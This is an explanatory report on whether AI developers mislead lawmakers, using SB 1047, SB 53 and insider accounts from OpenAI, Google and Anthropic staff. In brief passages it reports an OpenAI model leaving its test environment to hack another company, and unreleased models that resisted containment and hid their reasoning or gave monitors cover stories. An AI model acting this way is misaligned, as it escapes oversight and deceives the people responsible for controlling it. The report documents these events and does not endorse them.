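# Do AI developers mislead policymakers? The accounts of insiders and legislative staff, how to test them, and what safeguards would help

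## How AI developers deal with government, and what counts as misleading it

AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments in the United States and Europe have begun to regulate them, and the developers take part by testifying, writing letters, briefing officials in private and proposing changes to bills. Some former employees, lawmakers and legislative aides, who research, draft and negotiate bills for lawmakers, accuse developers of misleading the officials who write the rules. Other critics say developers instead exaggerate the danger of their own products, perhaps to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Both accusations concern what an official came to believe and how, so the same tests apply to both.

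This report refers to four pieces of legislation throughout. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to test models that cost more than $100 million to train and to keep the ability to shut them down, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Supporters and opponents disputed what the bill would do. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

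California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires "frontier" developers, which train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act closely follows the California law, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. According to another law firm, Davis Polk, frontier developers must file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents from 1 January 2027.

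The EU AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies to companies that place AI systems on the European market, wherever they are based. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, has had its full powers of investigation and enforcement since 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, although an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

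### Who speaks for a developer

Chief executives speak with the most authority, which comes partly from their social appeal. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and one expert remarked that politicians like to be near "the cool tech CEO". Policy staff do the daily work of following bills and meeting aides. Although they are employees, they may know only what engineers have told them about an unreleased model, which matters when somebody asks what they knew.

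AI developers also deal with government less directly, through hired lobbyists. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent, paid for 111 lobbyists and Meta for 86, according to the campaign group Issue One. Across the six technology companies in that count, 31 lobbyists came from outside firms that represented at least two of the six. Wei and colleagues describe AI companies hiring lobbying firms staffed by former congressional aides.

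A trade association speaks for many members, so it can make one company's preference look like an industry consensus, and larger members may have more influence over its position. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that such associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. An association's statement is therefore poor evidence of what a given member believes, though a member that pays for the lobbying bears some responsibility for it. Investors are separate from both developers and trade associations. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, fought SB 1047 in its own name.

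Political committees address voters, but officials also pay attention to them. The main type is the super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it stays independent of the candidates. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) traced two rival networks. OpenAI's president and investors in OpenAI funded Leading the Future. Donors to Public First, which supports tighter rules, include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Together the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. A lawmaker weighing an AI bill can draw conclusions from that spending without talking to either network.

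Spending on AI lobbying has grown quickly. Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The watchdog POGO calculated in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. These figures measure effort, but they don't show whether the lobbyists told the truth, or even whether they opposed oversight, since some of these companies favour more of it.

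### The channels, and the record each one leaves

Testimony and letters are the easiest to check because their exact wording is on record. For example, after Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, amended the bill, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that it was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. Anyone can read the letter and hold the company to what it said, including the qualifier "likely".

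Private briefings leave much less of a record. They happen in offices, at informational events and at what the experts in the 2024 interviews called salon dinners. Lawmakers find them hard to refuse because turning a lobbyist away looks like a snub. Federal disclosures list sums, topics and the bodies that lobbyists contacted. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) used them to report that Anthropic's lobbyists had met members of both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, on topics including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards. No public filing records what anyone said in those meetings.

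A bill's amendments can also be compared with what companies asked for. In 2024 a California bill to fine social media companies for harm to children came out of a Senate committee with lower fines and a higher legal threshold, and Pluribus News found that the changes closely followed Meta's recommendations. Josh Lowenthal, who wrote the bill, said they "completely changed" its intent, and shelved it. The comparison shows influence but not deception, because a company may ask for an amendment openly and give honest reasons. Most such requests are made out of public view. KQED noted in *AI Regulation Still in the Mix as California Legislature Returns to Session* that Silicon Valley's lobbying groups mostly kept their concerns about that year's AI bills inside Sacramento, with SB 1047 and its open letters as the exception.

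Public comments are written submissions to an agency that has proposed a rule or asked for information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract every source cited in 2,664 comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI. At equal length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than the rest, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This is decent evidence against a popular theory that companies influence regulators by overwhelming them with technical documents, at least in public comments. But the method counts citations, so it doesn't show whether a comment is accurate or misleading.

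Industry-funded research reaches officials indirectly, through academics and think tanks. Experts in 10 of the 17 interviews named academia as an important route for industry influence. Funding can have this influence without changing anyone's opinion. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can simply support people who already agree with them.

Finally, companies make voluntary promises, such as the safety commitments they made at the White House in 2023 or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more dangerous models. Experts in the same study worried that these promises "essentially" set the agenda for regulation, since an official who believes companies already do something has less reason to require it.

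### Why officials depend on developers for facts

Officials can test a released model themselves or ask a university to do it. Only the developer and people it gives access to can examine an unreleased model, and the developer also holds the training data, test logs and records of what went wrong. The experts in the 2024 interviews said companies used this advantage mainly by withholding information (OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models) and by choosing flattering examples to share.

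The new laws narrow the gap somewhat. In the findings at the head of SB 53, archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature declared that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough, and that government needs "timely and accurate information". But a developer owes its public transparency report only when it releases a model. Before that, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its own assessment of the risks from internal use. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, and the summary is exempt from public records requests. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, objects that developers write most of these disclosures themselves. The duty to report incidents also leaves out some events that officials might want to hear about. According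 to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the 2026 OpenAI hack known as the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model left its test environment and broke into another company's systems.

Policymakers' limited expertise makes this dependence worse. In September 2026, after Anthropic insiders had publicly warned that AI might kill everyone, the senior Democrat on one congressional committee said "it would be a waste" for committee staff to learn about AI in depth when a special committee could do that work (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Staff who don't study AI in depth will have to trust much of what the companies and their critics tell them.

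Scholars discuss this dependence under the heading of regulatory capture, the steering of regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Wei and colleagues require two things before they will use the word: a policy outcome against the public interest, and industry influence that produced it. Influence alone doesn't qualify, and they think some of it desirable, since companies do know things that regulators need. The classic theory has established firms lobbying for strict rules that keep newcomers out, which is roughly what people suspect when they accuse developers of exaggerating danger. Most of the interviewees feared the reverse, weak rules or none, and most did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time. (This was early 2024, before any of the state laws above.)

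A bleaker paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms include lobbying and private meetings as well as deception, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The concept is also of limited help in judging whether a company misled officials, because an industry can capture a regulator without saying anything untrue, and a committee that was lied to may still pass a good law.

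### Four ways to mislead, and five things that look similar

A misleading statement leaves the listener with a false belief, whether the statement is false or true but selective. The examples below are about an invented developer, Larkfield.

A *false statement* is the simple case, as when Larkfield's policy director tells a committee that outside experts tested the company's new model before release, when no outsider had tested it.

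A *misleading omission* leaves out a fact that the hearer needs to avoid being misled by the rest. The director says, truthfully, that outside experts tested the model and found no serious danger, but doesn't mention that they had two days and an early version that couldn't yet run code. Silence alone doesn't mislead, so Larkfield misleads nobody by keeping its training budget private, unless it has said something that would mislead people who don't know the budget.

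A company has a *private position that contradicts the public one* when it tells two audiences opposite things. For example, Larkfield's chief executive tells a newspaper that the company supports a reporting bill, and in the same week its lobbyists ask senators to kill it. Wei and colleagues report that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public, though they rely on press accounts. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047 while insisting that they supported reasonable regulation, but that is not in itself a contradiction, because a company can hold both views.

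*Concealed sponsorship* means paying for advocacy, research or a campaign group without letting officials know who pays. For example, Larkfield funds a "Small Software Alliance" whose letter to the committee never mentions Larkfield. In elections the usual term is dark money, which Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) defines as election spending by groups that don't disclose their sources. The Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups combined. Much of this money is publicly disclosed, and Sledge could name the backers of Leading the Future from public records.

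Much of the conduct that angers officials is none of these, and honest error is the most common kind. If Larkfield's director repeats a wrong figure that a colleague gave him, he has said something false without deceiving anyone. SB 53's ban on a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Honest error is no longer an excuse once he learns the right figure and doesn't correct the wrong one.

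Putting a company's statements in order of date, and checking what happened between them, can show whether it contradicted itself or changed its position for a reason. Anthropic, for example, took a more favorable view of SB 1047 after the bill was amended, so it was judging a different version of the bill. Breaking a promise may be a serious wrong, but it misleads officials only if the company never meant to keep the promise, or continued to assure them that it was keeping it.

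Hard bargaining covers threats and demands, such as "Pass this and we will leave the state." But a developer that says "Our board has voted to leave" is making a claim of fact, which is false if the board never met.

One-sided advocacy is harder to classify. Everyone in a committee room knows that lobbyists argue for their clients, so when the trade group Chamber of Progress derided SB 1047 as "based on science fiction fantasies", it gave lawmakers an opinion they could discount. Advocacy could sensibly be called misleading once lawmakers can no longer find the other side. Leaving out the best argument for a bill doesn't meet that test, because the bill's author will supply it. But if Larkfield describes its own test results and leaves out the bad ones, it misleads lawmakers, because nobody else in the room can supply them.

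### Five questions

To judge an accusation, ask these in order:

1. What exactly did the speaker say, and to whom?
2. Was it false or misleading?
3. Did the speaker know?
4. Was it material, that is, able to affect the decision that the official had to take?
5. Did an official rely on it?

Suppose a state senate committee is working on a bill that would make developers report any model, released or not, that can break into computer systems without human help. On 12 March Larkfield's policy director meets two of the committee's aides and tells them that no Larkfield model can do this. Ten days earlier the company's security team had watched an unreleased model do it in four of twenty trials. On 26 March the committee limits the bill to released models.

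The first question takes work to answer because there is no transcript. One aide wrote "no model can do it" and the other wrote "no model on the market can do it". Both notes are contemporaneous records, meaning they were made at the time of the event, but they conflict. The director's email the next morning settles the matter: "As I said, no Larkfield model has this ability."

That statement is false, given the four trials. If he had said "on the market", it would have been true but still misleading, because the aides were working on a bill that also covered unreleased models.

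Whether he knew is a separate question. The security team emailed its results to sixty people, including him, but he may not have read them. If his calendar shows he was in the meeting where the team presented the trials, he knew. If nobody told him, he made an honest error, and the remaining questions are whether whoever prepared him for the briefing knew, and what he did once he found out.

The false claim was clearly material, because it concerned the ability that the bill was about. A misstatement of the number of Larkfield's employees would probably not have been material. The evidence of reliance is the committee chair's memo of 24 March, which gives the briefing as the reason for the change. Without the memo, or with one from February promising the same change for reasons of cost, the claim would still have been false and material, but it would have changed nothing. How much that should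 matter in law depends on the rule, because legal duties to tell the truth treat reliance differently. On the current facts, a committee lawyer could write that Larkfield gave the aides false information on a material point and that the chair relied on it, but should not write that anyone "lied" until someone has seen the calendar.

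## What former employees have said

Former employees have rarely accused AI developers of misleading officials. Only one of the eight insider accounts described here does so, a letter that two former OpenAI employees wrote in August 2024 about the company's opposition to SB 1047. Two others concern the public, or research that officials use, and three concern a company's own staff or board. The remaining two, which include a resignation post that reached more than 100 million people, warn of danger without accusing anyone of deception.

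Anyone who quotes these accounts to a committee should distinguish claims about misleading staff from claims about misleading policymakers. Proof that a chief executive lied to his staff would be a good reason to check his testimony to senators more carefully, but it wouldn't show that the testimony was false.

### Misleading officials

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Senator Wiener on 21 August 2024, copied to Governor Newsom and the members of the State Assembly. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed it. He supported the bill's focus on safe development but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that if states compete with the federal government for the few people who understand these risks, everyone will have less expertise. He also warned that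 the bill would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". To support this warning, he quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California.

Kwon pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, the voluntary commitments developers had made at the White House, and bills in Congress as the federal alternative. He named three bills that OpenAI supported. He said one would give Congress's backing to the new US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to AI research, and the third would pay for AI education. As he described them, none of the three would require developers to do anything about the safety of their models.

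Two former employees answered the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), addressed to the governor and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. William Saunders had been on OpenAI's technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo on its policy staff, and both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely and honestly. They wrote that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "don't seem in good faith".

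They came closest to accusing the company of lying when they discussed the federal alternative. Existing federal efforts, they said, didn't protect whistleblowers and wouldn't stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe, so they were no substitute for SB 1047, "and OpenAI knows as much". The two men argued that Congress had made clear it wouldn't pass meaningful rules, and that if it did, it could override California's. They called the fear of an exodus "contrived", because OpenAI had said the same about the EU AI Act and no exodus followed, and because the bill would cover any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. They added that OpenAI had already promised, at the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, to do most of what the bill required. They cited Anthropic's handling of the bill as the better example, although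 they disliked some of the changes it had asked for.

Neither Saunders nor Kokotajlo described any internal discussion of Kwon's letter, and Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he had quit in April, four months before Kwon signed it. Their statement that "OpenAI knows as much" is therefore an inference. They thought the argument was too weak for OpenAI to have believed. They may well be right, but anyone who reads the two letters side by side is in nearly as good a position to judge. The charge about the exodus has a further problem, because Kwon was predicting what other people would do and didn't claim that OpenAI had plans to leave.

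Another passage in the letter could support a stronger case. In a list of reasons not to trust OpenAI, Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted its claim to have "strict internal security controls" with "a major security breach" and other security concerns. The quoted claim apparently comes from written testimony that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave to a Senate committee in May 2023, since the letter links to that testimony. The letter also links to a New York Times article, which reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. The case is stronger because it involves an exact statement to senators and a fact they might have wanted to hear with it.

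Even so, a company with strict controls can suffer a breach, and the letter doesn't cover what Altman knew about this one when he testified. The former employees who wrote it also didn't argue that any senator relied on the claim. They used the claim to show that OpenAI's assurances in general were worth little. A committee lawyer who wanted to pursue it would have to start almost from scratch, with the testimony and the date on which executives learned of the breach.

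They made a similar complaint about OpenAI's talk of "cautious" and "gradual" deployment. They wrote that GPT-4 had been released early in India, in breach of the company's own safety procedures. Here too they cited press reports, although both men were insiders. Only the letter's account of their own departure is plainly first-hand. They wrote that OpenAI had demanded they give up the right to criticise it or lose vested equity worth millions of dollars.

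OpenAI told reporters that it strongly disagreed with this description of its position on the bill, and referred them to Kwon's letter. The letter contains a small mistake that its critics missed. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" Biden's executive order, which he said included the voluntary commitments. Companies don't sign executive orders, and elsewhere in the letter Kwon correctly wrote that the commitments came before the order. The mistake seems like careless drafting, but it makes the federal arrangements sound firmer than they were.

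Former employees of Meta have also accused it of misleading officials, but mainly about matters other than AI. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a director of global public policy at Facebook, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that executives had lied to Congress about the company's dealings with China. Meta said her testimony was false. Her account isn't among the eight here because it mostly concerns Facebook's efforts to enter the Chinese market, but anyone investigating Meta should read it.

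### Misleading the public, or researchers whom officials rely on

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after years of policy research there. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he explained that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, but wrote that OpenAI "remains an exciting place for many kinds of work".

He made the accusation the following March, in posts on X, after OpenAI had published a document about its approach to safety. The document discussed GPT-2, a 2019 language model that the company had at first held back. OpenAI now presented that caution as part of an older view, in which it expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) to arrive in one sudden jump. In that view, it made sense to practise on weak systems by treating them as more dangerous than they looked. The company had since come to expect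 gradual progress, which made it sensible to release each system and learn from how people used it.

Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, replied that OpenAI was rewriting its history. OpenAI had released larger and larger versions over the course of 2019 and shared what it learned along the way, which was the approach it now claimed to have discovered later. He worried that if readers came to see the caution of 2019 as a mistake, people concerned about a new model would have to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and the company would keep releasing models until they did.

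This account is strong but limited. Brundage took part in the events, gave his name, and can point to OpenAI's 2019 announcements, which said it was releasing GPT-2 in stages because people might misuse it to generate deceptive or abusive text in bulk. The document itself gives OpenAI's side. A company is entitled to look back and decide that it was too careful, and people there may sincerely remember its motives differently from a former colleague. The document was written for the general public, and Brundage didn't point to an official who was misled. But officials have to decide how much evidence of danger to require before they act, and a false story about GPT-2 would push them toward requiring more.

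Tom Cunningham, who now works at the AI evaluation group METR, was an economist on OpenAI's economic research team and co-authored work there on how people use ChatGPT, according to his METR staff page, *Tom Cunningham*. Lawmakers who want to know how AI is affecting jobs have few other sources for such data, because only the company can see how its customers use the product. The company also employs the economists and decides what they publish, whereas outside academics paid by a company at least work for a university.

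Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 after concluding that it had become hard to publish high-quality research there, according to a WIRED story quoted at length in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Four people told WIRED anonymously that OpenAI had grown more guarded about research that showed AI harming the economy, and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham wrote of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and working as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. He declined to comment to WIRED. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that it had only expanded the team's scope.

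The story got harsher as outlets retold it. WIRED used the phrase "more guarded", while eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reported accusations of "censoring". CleanTechnica, quoting another site's summary, described the team as "acting like its employer's propaganda arm". Cunningham had described a tension, which is much milder, and the word "propaganda" appears to come from those retelling the story. Anyone citing him should use the wording closest to his own.

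If the four sources are right, officials who read OpenAI's economic papers may be seeing a selection that leaves out the bad news. That would be a misleading omission if OpenAI presented those papers as a fair picture of what it had found. Showing this would require a specific finding that the company held back and the published claim that the finding would have corrected. The reports include neither. Cunningham is the obvious person to ask, and a committee with subpoena power could also ask for his message.

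### Misleading staff or the board

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its nonprofit mission. In April 2025, twelve former employees tried to file a brief in the case, arguing that the company shouldn't be allowed to give up its nonprofit structure. They described the structure as a recruiting tool. The Decoder reports that some people who worried about AI safety had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed a nonprofit board would keep OpenAI honest.

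The brief came with a three-page sworn declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher. It concerns the exit terms that Saunders and Kokotajlo had complained about. Departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company, would lose equity they had already earned. At an all-staff meeting in 2024, Altman denied knowing that the clause existed. Vox then published leaked documents that he had signed, as Futurism recounts. Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

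Altman had already posted in May 2024 that he hadn't known about the clause, that he should have, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The dispute is about whether he knew. His signature is good evidence that the papers reached him, and a chief executive is responsible for what he signs, but busy people do sign long documents without reading every clause. An email explaining the clause to him would settle the question. Markov could report the denial and draw the same conclusion from the signature as anyone else could.

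Markov was working at Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, when he made this declaration. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is relevant to weighing his account. The court refused to accept the brief because it contained factual assertions and didn't help with the legal questions then at issue. The judge didn't decide whether Markov was right.

The case went to trial in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former members of OpenAI's board criticised Altman's honesty and integrity under oath in May, in a week when Musk's temper and technical competence were also criticised. OpenAI's position on the board's complaints dates from March 2024, when it announced that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. The announcement followed a law firm's review of the board's short-lived dismissal of Altman in November 2023.

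Accusations like these bear on policymakers indirectly. A developer that wants to avoid outside supervision will often point to its own board's oversight. If the chief executive didn't give the directors straight answers, that assurance is much less reliable, even when the company's lobbyists repeat it sincerely.

Google's case is about a military contract. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, spent the early months of 2026 trying to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful purpose. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes two things that could count as deception of staff.

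The first is that senior managers kept assuring him that the leadership cared about the same issues and wouldn't sign such a deal. News of the signing broke on 27 April. Turner hadn't believed the assurances, and had circulated a memo explaining why Google was likely to give in. But nothing in his account suggests that the managers were lying. They were predicting what their superiors would do, and seem to have been wrong.

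After the deal, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told staff that nothing had changed about the company's AI principles. This claim can be checked against the principles themselves. The 2018 version had a section headed "Applications we will not pursue", which ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced new principles without those prohibitions. Turner argues that Hassabis can't remove the prohibitions and then say that nothing has changed.

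The statement that "nothing's changed" would have given a false belief to an employee who had never read the 2018 list. Of the statements to staff described here, it is the easiest to test, since both versions of the principles are public. Hassabis could answer that the principle was always to weigh benefits against harms, and that the 2018 list merely applied it. Turner says Hassabis did defend a test under which the benefits must substantially outweigh the harms, and argued that Google needs to work with democratic governments. Turner also concedes that Google dropped its bid for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so the review process does stop some projects.

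Turner is unusually frank about the limits of his evidence. He left out most private conversations and tells readers that they can't verify his descriptions and should "weight them accordingly". He had written 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures and sent them to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy people evaluate them. According to the essay, they never did, and they stopped answering his messages. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Turner told the New York City Council in October that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing the terms. That differs slightly from the essay, where he also acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about.

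### Warnings that don't allege deception

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts on X, in which he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Many people considered him a whistleblower, and he is one in the broad sense, since he reported a danger he had seen from inside. He reported it as a belief, writing that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and he insisted that this was not a marketing stunt.

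The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts Coxon's time at Anthropic at three years, but the article divides those years between Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, found that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. Coxon offered his early departure as proof that he had nothing to gain by talking up Anthropic's value. That is fair, though he also told Mills that he still owns equity in OpenAI.

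In the same interview he said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. But his statement that he hadn't seen it happen makes it hard to cite Coxon as evidence that Anthropic deceives the public about its safety work.

Neither company answered the reporters' first requests for comment, but two current Anthropic employees publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, agreed that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

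These accounts bear on the opposite accusation, that developers exaggerate the danger. Coxon gave up money to say what he said, and Hubinger contradicted the idea that his employer has the danger under control. This is decent evidence that some of the fear inside these companies is sincere. It doesn't show that the fear is justified, or that every executive who expresses it to a senator feels it.

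On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. He came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Turner appeared by video under subpoena. Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. That claim is much easier to check, because an official could test it against a company's own review records. Kokotajlo, who now runs a research group called the AI Futures Project, told the council that OpenAI had needed days to discover the Hugging Face incident. He had left the company more than two years before it happened, so he was passing on what others had found.

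The companies sent representatives to respond, whom Chen (2026) listed before the hearing in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*: Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and policy staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They told the council that their products already improve people's lives and that they take safety extremely seriously, and they were open to some of its proposals. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not attend despite a subpoena. When Speaker Julie Menin asked the representatives to estimate the worst-case risk, none could give a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms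 to NYC council* (2026).

Dwyer's answer may have been evasive, but it wasn't misleading. Nobody has a reliable number, and the answer didn't suggest that the risk was small. Anthropic's position is slightly more awkward because Hubinger had published his own figure a month earlier. But he gave it as a personal estimate, and a colleague who declines to adopt it on the company's behalf hasn't hidden anything. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* has the full text of the ten-hour hearing, with 106 speakers. It is a much better source than a resignation post for exactly what a company told officials.

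The last account is the broadest and the hardest to check. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed people told Mills this. They described models that had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the humans monitoring them. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees who knew what a release would involve feared that executives would put profit before safety.

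Mills calls her sources "familiar with the internal debates", and some of them work outside the two companies. Two dozen is a lot of sources for a news story but a tiny part of two large workforces, and outsiders can't tell why these people in particular talked to her. The report is solid evidence that a serious argument is going on, but we can't infer much from it about how many employees are on each side.

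OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied that the debate was happening. Their leaders had said similar things in public. Altman had endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Hubinger had written in September that the pace was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

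Neither Mills's report nor Coxon's posts describe a lie to an official, but Mills's report suggests where to look for one, in the confidential risk summaries that large developers send California under SB 53. If employees think a model can't be contained and the summary for the same months describes the risk as well controlled, state officials, who can read the summaries, have a contradiction to investigate. Reporters can't make that comparison because the summaries are confidential.

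### The accounts side by side

In this table, "documented" means that someone can check the accusation itself against existing records. A public record of someone making the accusation isn't enough.

| Whom the company is said to have misled | Account | First-hand? | Named? | Documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | Saunders and Kokotajlo on OpenAI and SB 1047 | On their exit terms, yes; on the motives behind OpenAI's letter, no | Named | Partly: OpenAI's letter and Altman's Senate testimony are public, but not what the company knew |
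| The public | Brundage on OpenAI's history of GPT-2 | Yes | Named | Yes, in OpenAI's publications of 2019 and 2025 |
| Researchers and readers of research | Cunningham on OpenAI's economic research | Yes, but the public has it second-hand | Cunningham named; WIRED's four sources anonymous | Not publicly: his message is internal, and no withheld study has surfaced |
| Staff | Markov on Altman and the exit agreements | On the denial, yes; on what Altman knew, no | Named, under oath | Partly: Altman's signature is on leaked documents |
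| The board | Former OpenAI directors on Altman's honesty | Yes | Named, under oath | Their testimony is on record; press summaries don't identify supporting documents |
| Staff | Turner on Google's military contract and AI principles | Yes | Named | The change in principles, yes; the private assurances, no |
| Nobody: a warning of danger | Coxon on Anthropic and OpenAI | On working practices, yes; on extinction, a forecast | Named | No internal records, though two current employees back parts of it |
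| Nobody: a warning of danger | Mills's sources on unreleased models | Mixed: some work outside the companies | Anonymous | No |

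## What lawmakers, their aides and policy specialists have said

Only the people a company spoke to can report what it told them, though former employees can sometimes report what it knew. Lawmakers have often complained about the AI industry, mainly about pressure from money and lobbyists. They have alleged false statements less often, and usually by investors and trade groups. The clearest such allegation against a developer comes from New York, where the lawmaker who wrote the RAISE Act said that an Anthropic co-founder was perpetuating a falsehood.

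### Scott Wiener on SB 1047 and SB 53

Senator Wiener made his most detailed complaint in an open letter of 1 July 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He accused two investors, Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), of spreading false claims about SB 1047. He wrote that they had said the bill would send developers to prison for failing to foresee harm, in effect ban open-source models (which anyone may download and modify), and drive companies out of California because it covered only developers based there.

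He also complained that both firms had warned startups about new liability without mentioning that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under existing law.

Wiener's claim about prison is well supported. The bill allowed prison only for perjury, which requires a deliberate lie, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* agrees with him. His claim about open source is weaker. He wrote that the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control, but that he had recently amended it to make this "crystal clear". People who had criticised the earlier text may simply have found it unclear.

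Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in technology, though the firm was confident that Wiener meant well. Its chief legal officer returned the accusation, writing that Wiener's defence of the bill had "made certain legal claims inconsistent with a plain reading" of it, according to Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024).

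Wiener's letter is not evidence that a developer misled a legislator, because neither firm is an AI developer and he was objecting to what they had told startup founders and the public. But disputed claims about the bill did reach officials. *Lies and deception*, a polemic against Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, describes members of Congress objecting that SB 1047 relied on guidance that didn't exist. An advocate for the bill answered that the guidance did exist and that the bill didn't require anyone to follow it. Nancy Pelosi cited those members when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI then cited her and the members in its own letter. If the original claim was wrong, it could have spread this way without anyone knowing.

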